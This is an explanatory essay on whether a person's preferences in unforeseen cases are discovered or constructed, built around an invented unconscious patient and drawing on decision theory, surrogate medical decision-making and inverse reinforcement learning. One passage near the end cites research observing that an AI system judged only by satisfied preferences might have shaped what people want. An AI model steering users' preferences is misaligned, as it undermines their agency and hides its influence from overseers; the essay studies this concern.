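# Whether a person's values in a new kind of case are discovered or constructed

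## A choice the person never considered

Philosophers, economists, psychologists and medical ethicists all study what happens when a person faces a choice that none of her past decisions, statements or thoughts cover. Some hold that there is already a fact about what she wants, which questioning or reflection reveals, while others hold that the questioning or reflection partly creates the answer. The disagreement matters in practice whenever one person must choose for another, most obviously in hospitals, where relatives decide for patients who cannot speak.

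Elena, an invented patient, is 64 and unconscious after a brain infection. She will die within days unless her doctors give her a new treatment that would restore her health but erase her memory of the last ten years. She met Daniel nine years ago and married him two years later, long after she had stopped expecting to marry again. She prized that marriage and her independence, and she often said that she did not want to be a burden on her two children. She left no instructions that mention memory, and she had never heard of a treatment that saves a life but erases years of memory. Her daughter Marta has the legal authority to decide, and the doctors ask her what Elena would want.

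Marta knows her mother well and is still stuck, because each thing Elena cared about gives reasons on both sides. Elena would wake able to run her own life, but she would rely on other people to tell her what had happened in it. Daniel would keep his wife, though she would not recognise him. The children would still have a mother, but they might spend years telling her about a decade she had lost. When Marta asks what her mother *really* wants, she might mean a ranking of the two outcomes that already exists in Elena's mind, the choice Elena would make if she could wake for an hour, or whichever outcome best fits the person Elena was. The phrase may also not refer to anything yet.

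### Preferences, values and gaps

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) calls a subjective comparative evaluation. A value is what a person cares about for its own sake and would give as a reason for a preference. Elena preferred her own flat to a room in Marta's house, and would have given independence as her reason if Marta had asked. The psychologist Fischhoff (2006) argues in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* that people cannot know what they want in every possible situation, so they have to build specific preferences from more basic values.

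Standard decision theory assumes that the rankings are already all there. The name for this assumption is *completeness*. Write A ≽ B for "the person finds A at least as good as B". Her preferences are complete if, for every pair of options A and B,

A ≽ B or B ≽ A (or both).

If both hold, she is indifferent. If only one holds, she prefers that option. Completeness rules out any pair for which neither holds.

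A small improvement to one option can distinguish such a gap from indifference. Suppose Elena were indifferent between dying and living on without the ten years. She should then prefer a slightly better treatment, one that erased nine years and eleven months, to dying. If she has no ranking at all, the extra month need not give her one. Lederman (2023) gives an example with the same structure in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*. A consumer with no settled exchange rate between apples and oranges may be unable to rank losing two apples for three oranges against losing two oranges for three apples. She may still be unable to rank the trades if the first one includes a fourth orange.

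Lederman quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann, who remarked in 1962 that completeness is "perhaps the most questionable" of all the axioms of utility theory. Aumann thought that completeness, like other axioms, was inaccurate as a description of real life. He singled it out because he also could not see why rationality should demand it.

In ordinary life, people have little reason to fill the gaps in their preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone choosing among five objects has no need to rank the other four if she knows she likes the first one best. Other gaps persist because a person cannot compare the considerations on a common scale. The encyclopedia's example is a choice between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda.

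Most experiments on choice hide such gaps because they make people choose. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) let participants skip any pair of options they could not rank. Across several versions of the experiment, more than 1,300 people compared simple gambles, such as one that paid $2 if a dictionary's word of the day was a verb and $14 if it was not. Participants had a reason to skip honestly because the researchers used the answers to estimate each person's preferences, then paid her whatever the estimate predicted she would pick in a question she never saw. In the main sample, 39% of participants reported at least one pair they could not rank, though they reported such gaps in only about 3% of comparisons. With more complex and ambiguous options, 76% of participants reported a gap.

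Ignorance of the odds does not seem to be the main cause of these gaps. Among people who said they were certain of the odds, 36% still reported a gap, compared with 43% of those who were unsure, so more information would often not have helped. Nielsen and Rigotti also gave the same people the same pairs without letting them skip any, and 95% contradicted at least one preference they had stated when they were free to skip. They interpret these reversals as gaps that people had not noticed or not reported, though some could simply be errors.

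Other experiments give similar evidence. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, found that about half of their participants chose in a pattern that does not fit models combining completeness with one other standard axiom, so on that result alone either assumption could be wrong. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) studies people who sometimes put off choosing when allowed to. A model with consistent but incomplete preferences describes most of them better than a model with a full ranking does. All these experiments involve small, artificial choices, and gaps in preferences are rare in the simplest ones. Elena's choice is very different from a $14 gamble, and the rise from 39% to 76% suggests that gaps become more common as options become harder to understand.

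### What makes a case uncovered

Elena's choice is an *uncovered case*, meaning one on which a person has no settled preference because nothing like it had come up. A choice can be new without being an uncovered case. Elena had never considered whether she would want a sober or a drunk surgeon for this treatment, but she clearly preferred a sober one.

A choice can be hard even though the person has considered it at length, as when a man has spent months deciding whether to have another round of chemotherapy and is still torn. Forgetting a choice is also different from never having considered it. If Elena had read about such a treatment years ago, made up her mind and then completely forgotten, she would once have had an answer, and an old letter might record it.

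It is harder to distinguish a choice the person never considered from one where she had a preference but never expressed it. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with S, a 26-year-old woman left in a persistent vegetative state by a cardiac arrest. She made no advance directive, a document setting out the care she would want if she lost the ability to decide, and her husband and parents disagree about her wishes. Many people have thought about vegetative states, so S may have had a firm view and told nobody, in which case her family lacks only evidence of it. Under the usual legal rules, as *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* describes them, a proxy follows the directive if there is one, otherwise reconstructs what the patient would have decided, and falls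 back on her best interests if she never expressed a relevant preference. That last rule applies whether or not she had a preference.

Medical choices that the patient never considered are probably common. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) observe in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* that no advance directive, however detailed, gives clear instructions for every clinical scenario. In *Reconstruction of patients' treatment preferences in disorders of consciousness*, Kok, van Erp and colleagues (2025) reviewed thirty studies of patients in comas and similar states. Sudden accidents often cause these conditions, and the patients have almost never thought explicitly about the treatment they would want.

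An uncovered case may still have an answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts incomplete preferences by whether and how a person could complete them. There may be exactly one way, which she could find by introspection or logical inference. There may be several, with the result undetermined, or there may be none. Elena's values might allow only one answer once somebody thinks them through, they might allow both, or she might find it impossible to compare losing her marriage with losing her life.

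A *resolving procedure* is any method that yields an answer in an uncovered case. If Elena were awake, the doctors could question her or give her time to reflect. Because she isn't, Marta can try to predict her choice, weigh what she cared about, or hold a family vote. The details of a procedure may greatly affect the answer. Kok and colleagues expect that a doctor who asks what the patient *would have wanted* will tend to draw out her past values, while a doctor who asks *who the patient is* will get an account of her identity. Marta might refuse the treatment if the first question reminds her of her mother's remarks about being a burden, but accept it if the second leads her to describe a woman who started again at 55.

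### Found or made

One simple answer to Marta's question is that the fact already exists and can be found. In *Knowing What You Want*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1980) describe this as an article of faith among people who study value and choice. On this view, people have reasonably well-defined opinions about how desirable things are, even if they have never put them into words, and careful questioning is a neutral way to draw them out.

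The rival answer is that the procedure's result is partly constructed. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, reviews two decades of experiments and concludes that in complex and perhaps unfamiliar choices, such as choosing a surgical treatment, people construct their preferences on the spot rather than reading them off a "master list". He repeats a joke about three baseball umpires that the psychologist Amos Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler had used. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third insists that "they ain't nothing till I call them". The first two agree that a pitch was already a ball or a strike before anyone called it, and differ only about how well they can see which it was. Similarly, someone who thinks that Elena's preference already exists can still doubt that Marta, or Elena herself, sees it clearly.

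The medical literature is divided along similar lines. Kok and colleagues describe a *correspondence* view, which holds that a good reconstruction matches the patient's actual preference, and a *coherence* view, which holds that it fits her life story. Defenders of the coherence view argue that the patient may never have formed a preference for the reconstruction to match. They also admit that a life story can continue in more than one way that makes sense.

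What would count as a mistake by Marta depends on whether the answer is discovered or constructed. A discovered answer is fixed before the procedure runs, so she could miss it even with the best intentions. Relatives apparently often do. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006), a review of the evidence, found that proxies mispredict patients' end-of-life preferences in a third of cases. Calculating that figure requires a right answer to compare each prediction with. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes one established method, which is to present a competent person with a hypothetical scenario and compare her reply with her relative's prediction. In an uncovered case, though, she may first form a view during the interview, and then it is unclear what the relative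 failed to predict.

No one can check the answer afterwards either. Earp and colleagues point out that even a patient who recovers may not say what she would have said before the illness. Elena's case is extreme because, if she woke and said she was glad to be alive, she would not remember the marriage she had lost.

If the answer is constructed, it is right at least partly because the procedure produced it, so a mistake can't be a failure to match an answer that already existed. Marta could still reason badly, for example by misunderstanding the prognosis or failing to consider Daniel, even if there was no single correct answer for her to reach.

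Responsibility for an answer also depends on whether it was discovered or constructed. A daughter who helped to make the answer, rather than only passing on her mother's wish, shares responsibility for the decision. The same applies to advisers. Slovic reports the philosopher Douglas MacLean's argument about informed consent, in which a doctor supplies the facts and the patient decides. If the way the doctor informs and questions the patient helps to construct her preference, the doctor cannot claim to have only supplied facts. MacLean concludes that doctors should help construct preferences consciously and without dominating the patient.

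American Medical News' *1 in 3 surrogate decision-makers carries lasting emotional burden* (2011) describes a review of 40 studies, which found that a third of proxies suffer stress, guilt or other upsetting emotions, often for months and sometimes for years. Advance directives ease the stress. We would expect this if reporting a wish is easier than making a decision, although a directive also spares the family some uncertainty and perhaps some quarrels. Earp and colleagues hope that a language model trained on a patient's own writings could relieve proxies by predicting her preferences, but they want the relatives and the medical team to remain responsible for the decision.

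### What the fact might consist in

If there is a fact about what Elena wants, there are four main candidates for what it consists in. It might be her *behaviour*, the pattern of her choices over 64 years. It might be a *counterfactual choice*, the one she would make if she could understand her situation and decide, which is what a proxy tries to work out under the medical standard of substituted judgement. It might be a *latent preference*, a stable ranking behind choices that bias or inexperience distorts. Earp and colleagues mention a patient whose morbid fear of needles prevented him from consenting to intravenous drugs, and they would follow his deeper values over his refusal. Or it might be an *idealised preference*, what Elena would want if she were better informed, more reflective or more consistent. These candidates can conflict. If Elena were woken for an hour and told the truth,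 she might refuse out of horror at forgetting Daniel, but she might accept if she had a year to think and the chance to meet people who had lost a decade.

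## What separates a discovered answer from a constructed one

When Marta concludes that her mother, Elena, would want the treatment, she has *discovered* this if it was already true, and *constructed* it if her procedure at least partly made it true. An answer can be constructed even if Elena's values exclude many others before Marta begins.

Three tests help to distinguish discovery from construction. The first is whether the procedure gave the answer because it was right, as in discovery, or the answer is right because the procedure gave it, as in construction. The second is whether the procedure could give a wrong answer even when carried out correctly. The third is whether a different sound procedure would have given the same answer.

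### What explains what

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, which Benjamin Jowett summarises in the Project Gutenberg edition, Socrates and Euthyphro try to define piety. Euthyphro proposes that the pious is whatever is dear to the gods. Socrates objects that one god may like what another hates, so they settle on what all the gods love. They still have to decide whether the gods love an action because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. An action is dear to the gods because they love it, just as a thing is in a carried state because someone carries it. But if the gods love pious actions because they are pious, piety must be something more than the gods' love.

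Any sensible procedure would conclude that Elena wanted a sober surgeon, and it would do so because she already wanted one. But if she woke with no leaning towards treatment or refusal, talked to Daniel for an hour and came to want the treatment, she would want it because of the conversation.

The philosopher Crispin Wright called this choice between explanations the Euthyphro contrast and devised a way to settle it, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* explains with colours and shapes. Let C stand for good conditions for judging colour, such as an attentive person with normal eyesight looking at a nearby object outdoors on a cloudy summer's day. Then

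if C holds, (x is red ↔ the person judges that x is red).

The double arrow means that each side is true whenever the other is, but it leaves open why they match. The person's judgement might *track* a colour the object has anyway, or it might help *determine* what colour the object is.

Wright holds that judgements determine the facts only if the formula meets four requirements. Anyone who understands "red" must be able to see that the formula is true without doing experiments. The formula's conditions must be specific, because "whatever it takes to get the colour right" would make it trivially true. The conditions must also not assume any fact about the object's colour. Finally, nothing else may better explain why the judgements match the facts. Wright thinks colour meets all four requirements.

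Shape fails the test for being constructed by judgement. A person has to look at an object from several sides to judge its shape, and the shape must stay the same while she does so. This assumes that the object already has a shape. Having several people look at once would avoid that assumption, but measurement could still show that they were all wrong, and we know only from experience that careful looking agrees with careful measuring. Pain fails the test for a different reason. People's judgements about their own pain are correct because they feel it, and judging that one is in pain does not create the pain.

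Intention is the closest of Wright's cases to Elena's. Wright thinks that if someone sincerely judges that she intends to go shopping, her judgement normally determines that she has that intention, though her later conduct can overturn it by showing that she deceived herself. If preferences work the same way, Elena could partly settle what she wants by waking and reaching a view. Marta could not settle it for her on this account, because the authority belongs to the person whose intention it is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some other philosophers give this role to an interpreter's best judgement, which would leave more room for a proxy to construct an answer.

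A fact that exists independently of our judgements should explain more than those judgements. Wright (1995), in *Truth in Ethics*, gives the example of a frozen pond. The ice explains why someone believes the pond is frozen, but also why the goldfish gather at the bottom and why a person who steps on it slips. Wright uses the example to cast doubt on independent moral facts, but one can also apply it to wants. Elena's preference for her own flat could explain why she kept paying the rent and changed the subject whenever Marta mentioned the spare room. A preference about losing ten years of memory explains nothing she ever did. This is only weak evidence that she had no such preference, because a preference that never had occasion to affect her behaviour would also leave few traces.

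### Whether a careful procedure could still be wrong

Constructed answers can be mistaken too. Even if human judgements determine colours, a colour-blind person in a dim room can wrongly call a red car brown. The useful test for a discovered answer is therefore whether it could be false even after a flawless procedure. Someone who looks carefully at a table can still get its shape wrong, but on Wright's account, someone who looks carefully in good light cannot get its colour wrong.

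Suppose Marta knew everything about the life of her mother, Elena, and made no error of fact or logic. Someone who believes in discovery must hold that Marta could still reach the wrong answer, and must explain what would make it wrong. A ranking already in Elena's mind, if there is one, would make it wrong. It is harder to believe that Elena wants the treatment even though nothing in her mind, behaviour or reflections could ever show it. Wright similarly argues that it seems senseless to suppose a situation is truly funny even though no human being could ever recognise that it is.

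### When procedures agree or disagree

If two photographs of the same scene show incompatible things, something went wrong with one of the cameras or with the person using it. Wright argues that anyone who thinks judgements represent independent facts must treat conflicting judgements in the same way. If Elena's answer already exists, two procedures that give different answers cannot both have worked properly. However, we cannot infer discovery from agreement or construction from disagreement.

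Procedures can agree because they share a bias. All of Marta's procedures depend on her memories, so if she remembers her mother as more independent than she was, they will all be biased in the same direction. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with the ratings that companies use to train language models. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give consistent answers, even if the researchers also wanted to know whether a reply was emotionally supportive. Asking her again will not reveal the problem, so someone has to find out how she understands the word.

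Agreement also leaves open which explains which. Socrates and Euthyphro had already assumed that all the gods agree when Socrates asked whether the gods love the pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it.

A person's choices can conflict because one of them was badly measured. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) imagine someone who chooses one option when she hears the alternatives described, but another when part of the description is given to her in writing in a dark room. Her choices conflict only because she could not read the written part. If Marta refused the treatment because she mistakenly believed it would erase fifty years, her refusal would be equally poor evidence that her mother had no settled view. Conflict is evidence that values are constructed only if someone has checked that each procedure worked properly.

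### Four procedures and three options

A middle position is that Elena's values before her illness fix a range of answers, and a procedure can construct an answer only within that range. To find the limits of the range, one looks at what all acceptable procedures have in common. An answer is *determinate* if every admissible resolving procedure agrees on it. For a pair of options x and y,

x is determinately better than y for Elena if every admissible procedure ranks x above y.

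Bernheim and Rangel propose a similar rule for people whose choices are inconsistent. On their rule, x beats y if the person never chooses y when x is available. If she sometimes chooses x and sometimes y, perhaps because they appeared in a different order, neither beats the other. The rule does not require a true preference behind the choices, so people who disagree about whether there is one can all use it.

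Suppose the doctors could also perform a painful operation that would do Elena no good. Marta now has three options and tries four ways of choosing among them. She goes through her mother's past remarks about illness and dependence. She imagines her mother awake for an hour and told the truth. She considers which outcome fits the story of her mother's life. Finally, she imagines her mother with a year to think and the chance to meet people who had lost a decade.

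| Procedure | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past remarks | Refusal | Treatment | Operation |
| An imagined hour awake | Refusal | Treatment | Operation |
| The story of her life | Treatment | Refusal | Operation |
| An imagined year of reflection | Treatment | Refusal | Operation |

If all four rankings are admissible, treatment and refusal are both determinately better than the operation, but it is indeterminate which of the two is better. A three-to-one split would have had the same result, because the rule requires unanimity. The split also doesn't show that Elena is indifferent between them, since a treatment that erased one month less might leave all four rankings unchanged.

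Marta's mother, Elena, disliked pain, and the operation offers nothing she cared about. These facts explain, independently of the procedures, why Elena would reject it. They are therefore better evidence that Marta has discovered Elena's view than agreement between the procedures, which would not prove it alone. No similar explanation favours treatment over refusal, because Elena's values give reasons for both. On the middle position, Marta can discover that Elena would reject the operation, but any answer she reaches about the treatment is partly constructed.

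The doctors can rule out the operation straight away, because that part of the answer is determinate. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), which tests how language models reason about preferences, makes the general point that an action can be justified without a unique best answer if it is acceptable under every admissible possibility. If the doctors could safely keep Elena stable for one more day while Marta searched for old letters, that might also be acceptable under all four procedures. Confidence does not show that an action meets this standard. A model can confidently choose an action that fails under one of the possibilities, just as Marta might feel sure about refusal while two of her four procedures lead to treatment.

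### Who decides which procedures count

All of this depends on which procedures are admissible, and somebody has to decide that. Marta could make treatment determinately better than refusal by excluding her mother's past remarks, because Elena never had memory loss in mind when she made them, and the imagined hour, because it is too short for such a decision. Daniel could instead make refusal determinately better by excluding the life story, because Marta has to write its next chapter herself, and the imagined year, because it might turn Elena into someone she never was.

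There are fifteen ways to keep at least one of the four procedures. Three make treatment determinately better than refusal, three make refusal determinately better, and nine leave their ranking indeterminate. The operation comes last in all fifteen, so that result doesn't depend on which of the four we trust, though a fifth procedure could overturn it. Excluding procedures can create determinate rankings but never remove them, and the reverse is true of adding them. The same holds for excluding or adding choices under Bernheim and Rangel's rule.

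Real data can be just as sensitive to such decisions. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This does not show that the new verdicts were better, since a rater may consistently measure the wrong thing.

Counting how many procedures support each answer will not settle the question. Bernheim and Rangel point out that one can always invent more variants of a choice situation, so Daniel could outvote Marta by adding two imagined cases, one with two hours awake and one with three. The situation in which a person decides best may also be a rare one.

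Asking which procedure Elena would trust doesn't help much either. Suppose she once told Daniel to ignore her first reactions and wait until she had thought things over. This favours the imagined year, but it is also one of her past remarks, and Marta would need a reason to let it overrule the others. Bernheim and Rangel describe the same problem with someone who plans one thing the day before and does another when the time comes. The person must also choose in advance which of the two to trust, so that choice resembles the plan and isn't neutral. One could ask for a further choice about that choice, but there is no natural place to stop.

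The philosopher David Enoch raises a deeper objection, which Sobel (2009) sets out and tries to answer in *Subjectivism and Idealization*. We clean a watch and check its battery because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, the watch would always be right, and we would have no such reason to clean it. Likewise, if procedures make answers right, it is hard to see why anyone should exclude bad procedures. The exclusions look like an attempt to reach an answer that somebody already believes is correct. *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, a later reply to Sobel, observes that philosophers who ground such facts in people's responses rarely let all the actual responses count.

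Sobel replies that even if no answer exists beforehand, there is reason to exclude some responses, because the person should respond to the option as it really is. In a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best, the organisers might have her cleanse her palate between flavours and vary the order, so that toothpaste doesn't spoil the first one. They can do this without knowing which flavour she will prefer.

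This seems right but incomplete. It explains why Marta should exclude a procedure that gets the prognosis wrong, and it fits Bernheim and Rangel's proposal to set aside choices in which a person misunderstands her options. In one of their examples, an American visitor to Britain steps into the road after looking only to the left, which doesn't show that she wants to be hit by a car.

But an accurate description of the treatment does not determine how long Elena should have to think about it. Her horror at the thought of forgetting Daniel might distort her judgement, or it might be part of understanding what she would lose. A rule that allows only procedures that give her marriage its proper weight would come close to assuming the answer.

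Wright found the same difficulty with moral judgements. To say that a remark is culpably insensitive if a suitable judge would think so, we have to say who counts as suitable. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that already takes some knowledge of right and wrong. Marta can defend some exclusions on the facts alone, but for others she needs a premise about what her mother wanted or what counts as a mistake, which she could not get by observing her mother.

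### What indeterminacy is not

Searching for more evidence, such as an old letter, might help when an answer exists but is unknown, but it cannot help when there is no determinate answer. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) draws a similar distinction between problems that lack an answer because information about preferences is missing and problems that have no solution under standard rules for group choice. Leading language models systematically failed to distinguish questions that had a determined answer from those that did not. People might well make the same mistake, and Elena's family could then spend her last days looking for a letter she never wrote.

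A vague word has unclear boundaries. Elena said she did not want to be a burden. Needing an hour of help a week clearly would not make her one and needing constant nursing clearly would, but there is no exact number of hours at which she would become one. Making the word precise might settle whether she would be a burden after the treatment, but it would not show whether avoiding that mattered more to her than staying alive. Wright sets vagueness aside for the related reason that two people can disagree about a borderline case without either having made a mistake.

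Someone whose preferences change may have a clear preference at every moment. Elena might have wanted to refuse before she met Daniel and to accept afterwards. The procedure for finding out a preference can also change it, and the change is then easy to mistake for a discovery. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a red chameleon in a dark room that turns green when someone switches on the light to check its colour. Wright's solution is to apply the formula only to the colour the chameleon has once the light is on. Similarly, if Elena woke and the doctors questioned her, her reply might be a good guide to what she wanted by the end of the conversation, but not to what she wanted before it.

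Whether an answer was discovered or constructed matters more if whoever asks also benefits from the answer. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if we judge an AI system only by whether it satisfies the preferences people express, we cannot tell a system that respects their agency from one that has shaped what they want. Similarly, if a relative persuades a patient to change her mind and then reports her wishes accurately, the accuracy of the report does not reveal the relative's influence.

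Marta and Daniel might also disagree. One of them may be wrong about what Elena preferred, or they may want different things for her without disagreeing about her wishes. Whether the family agrees doesn't show whether Elena's preference was determinate.

What Elena wants is also a different question from what is right. Moral realists believe that some actions are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks about them. A realist might hold that Marta has a duty to follow her mother's wishes, whether or not anyone recognises it. But what the duty requires depends on those wishes, which are facts about Elena's psychology. If they don't settle the question of treatment, a realist has to look elsewhere, perhaps to Elena's welfare or to what Marta owes Daniel. Someone who thinks that people construct morality can also believe that Elena had made up her mind years ago.

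## Why behaviour cannot reveal both preferences and rationality

If there is a fact about what Elena wants, the simplest place to look for it is her behaviour. She kept her own flat although Marta had offered her a room, so she preferred the flat. Economists call this inference *revealed preference*. Paul Samuelson used it in the 1940s to derive consumers' preferences from what they buy, assuming that they choose rationally.

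Without that assumption, the inference can fail. If Elena missed a concert because she wrote down the wrong date, her absence does not show that she preferred to stay at home. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, accept that revealed preference is often a reasonable approximation, but point out that people who fail to achieve a goal within their reach did not necessarily want to fail.

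To infer Elena's preferences from her behaviour, an observer therefore has to work out both what she wanted and how well she pursued it. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot determine both, even if the observer knows everything she would ever do. It is easier to start with a milder problem, which remains even if we know that a person is perfectly rational.

### What rational behaviour leaves hidden

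A *reward function* states in numbers how much a person wants each action in each situation. Write r(s, a) for the reward of taking action a in situation s. Actions also lead to new situations, which have rewards of their own, so a rational person maximises the expected total

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is her reward now, r₁ is her reward at the next step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Her *policy* is a description of what she does in every situation.

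Economists and computer scientists both try to infer the reward function from the policy, which economists call *dynamic discrete choice* and computer scientists call *inverse reinforcement learning*. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields and find that they have arrived at similar mathematics. The largest real-world application Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer what travellers care about in a route.

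A reward function is *identifiable* if the data fix it uniquely, given stated assumptions. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes identification as whether data can distinguish the true model from alternatives that would produce the same observations. A person's behaviour does not identify her reward function, even when she is rational. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare rescaling all the rewards to counting in cents instead of dollars. Adding the same amount to every reward makes no difference either, because the person gets it whatever she does.

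Another part matters more. Let Φ(s) be any number attached to situation s, and let E[Φ(s′)] be the average of that number over the situations s′ to which action a may lead. Then the reward function

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

leads a rational person to make exactly the same choices as r. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied this change, which researchers call *reward shaping*. To see why it has no effect, add up the extra terms along any sequence of situations s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

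[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

Every number after the first is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. Only −Φ(s₀) is left, and it depends on the situation the person is already in, so all her options lose the same amount and their ranking stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that shaping and rescaling are the only changes that are safe without further assumptions about the environment.

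Consider someone who eats when she is hungry and leaves the table when she is full. Eating makes her full, and if she leaves she will be hungry by the next meal. Let γ be ½. Both columns of this table explain her behaviour:

| Situation and action | She likes eating | She likes being full |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry, eat | 1 | −1 |
| Hungry, leave | 0 | 0 |
| Full, eat | −1 | 1 |
| Full, leave | 0 | 4 |

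The right-hand column is a shaped version of the left-hand one, with Φ(hungry) = 0 and Φ(full) = −4. For example, the reward for eating when hungry becomes 1 + ½ × (−4) − 0 = −1. If she is hungry now and acts as usual from the next step on, eating is worth 4/3 in total and leaving is worth 2/3 in both columns. If she is full, the totals for eating and leaving are both 4 higher in the right-hand column than in the left-hand one, so she still leaves.

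Now give her a food that never makes anyone full. Whether she eats or leaves, she will be hungry at the next step, so only the immediate reward matters. The woman who likes eating will eat, because eating gives her 1 and leaving gives her 0, while the woman who likes being full will leave, because eating gives her −1 and leaving gives her 0. Two reward functions that no observation could tell apart in the old environment predict opposite choices in the new one. Rawat and Rust stress this danger because economists often want to predict how people will respond to an untried policy, such as a large cut in Denmark's very high tax on new cars.

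Elena's treatment is also a new environment. She may have kept her flat because she enjoyed running her own life, or because she feared that moving in would eventually make her a burden on Marta. Either motive would explain why she stayed. But the treatment would let her run her own life again while making her depend on her family for knowledge of ten years of her own history, so the two motives may well lead to different answers about whether to have it.

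Economists had worked out the extent of this ambiguity by 2002. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) recounts how Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar studied people who choose better options more often than worse ones, but not always, and proved that two reward functions produce the same choice frequencies only if one is a shaped version of the other. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives the corresponding result for computer science, with a count that makes it intuitive. With n situations and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The frequencies in each situation must add up to 1, so only n(k − 1) of them are independent. That leaves n numbers free, one for each situation, which are the values of Φ. In the eating example there are four rewards and two independent frequencies, so two numbers remain free.

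The limit still stands in the most recent work. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) point out that the logarithm of a person's choice frequencies is a reward function that fits her behaviour perfectly, though it describes someone for whom the future makes no difference. They show that this reward function is still good enough for some purposes, such as comparing how well two policies would serve her in the environment where she made those choices.

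Economists usually remove the ambiguity by assuming that they know the reward of one action in every situation. Kang calls this a normalisation that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent, while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Whether the assumption matters depends on how we use the model. It never worsens the fit to the choices already observed, so it is harmless if we only want to describe them. But if we assume that leaving the table is worth 0 in both situations, we get the left-hand column of the table whether or not that assumption is true. We will then wrongly predict that a woman who likes being full will eat the food that never fills her.

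### Watching the same person in different environments

An observer can learn which column is right by serving the new food. Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter who can freely choose the environments needs only a small number of them to find a rational person's reward function, apart from its units and starting point. The experimenter still cannot rule out a reward of 0 everywhere, which fits any behaviour in any number of environments. Someone who cares about nothing may do anything.

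Cao and colleagues showed that observing a person in two environments is typically enough to determine their reward function up to a constant, provided that actions have sufficiently different consequences in the two environments or the person discounts the future differently in them. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the result to several people who share a reward function but face different environments.

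In principle, observers can therefore resolve much of the ambiguity about a rational person, but this is harder in an uncovered case. Cao and colleagues note that observers learn nothing about the rewards in a situation the person can never reach from where she started. Elena moved house, changed jobs and married late, which gave Marta many environments to learn from, but Elena never lived without the last ten years of her memory.

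All these results also assume that we know how the person turns her wants into choices. Usually nobody knows exactly how a person is biased, and even if we did, her behaviour might not reveal what would be best for her. Under *exponential* discounting, each further step of delay reduces a reward's weight by the same factor, as γ does above. Many people are instead impatient about today and patient about next year. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves that in some environments, for any reward function such a person might have, there is another that would produce the same behaviour but make a different course of action best.

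### When the person may be irrational

Armstrong and Mindermann consider an observer who does not know how rational a person is. In their model, the policy π specifies which action she takes in every situation. The reward function R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The *planner* p is the rule, including any biases, that turns a reward function into a policy. A perfectly rational planner would produce the policy with the highest total reward, while other planners might produce the policy of someone forgetful, impatient or easily frightened.

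A planner and a reward function are *compatible* with the person's policy if the planner turns that reward function into that policy:

p(R) = π.

The observer wants to find the pair that really describes her. To give him the best possible chance, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that he knows π completely. He can predict everything she will do, so he has nothing left to learn by watching her.

Their first theorem has two parts. The first is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives, including R. The second is that for any planner that can produce π, there is some reward function from which it does so, which is true by definition.

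Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial, but the theorem implies that behaviour does not rule out any reward function. Whatever we suppose Elena wanted, some set of biases would have made her live exactly as she did.

We can't draw conclusions about what is likely without first having some view about planners, even if most of these planners seem absurd. Suppose each of the four rewards in the eating example can only be −1, 0 or 1, which gives 81 possible reward functions. With two actions in each of two situations, there are four possible policies, and a planner assigns one of them to each reward function. For any reward function, exactly a quarter of all possible planners produce the policy we observed. If we start by treating all planners as equally likely, then learning the policy doesn't change how likely each of the 81 reward functions is.

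Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's principle that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is. To judge how strongly a policy supports a reward function, we need to know how likely each planner is, and the policy does not contain that information.

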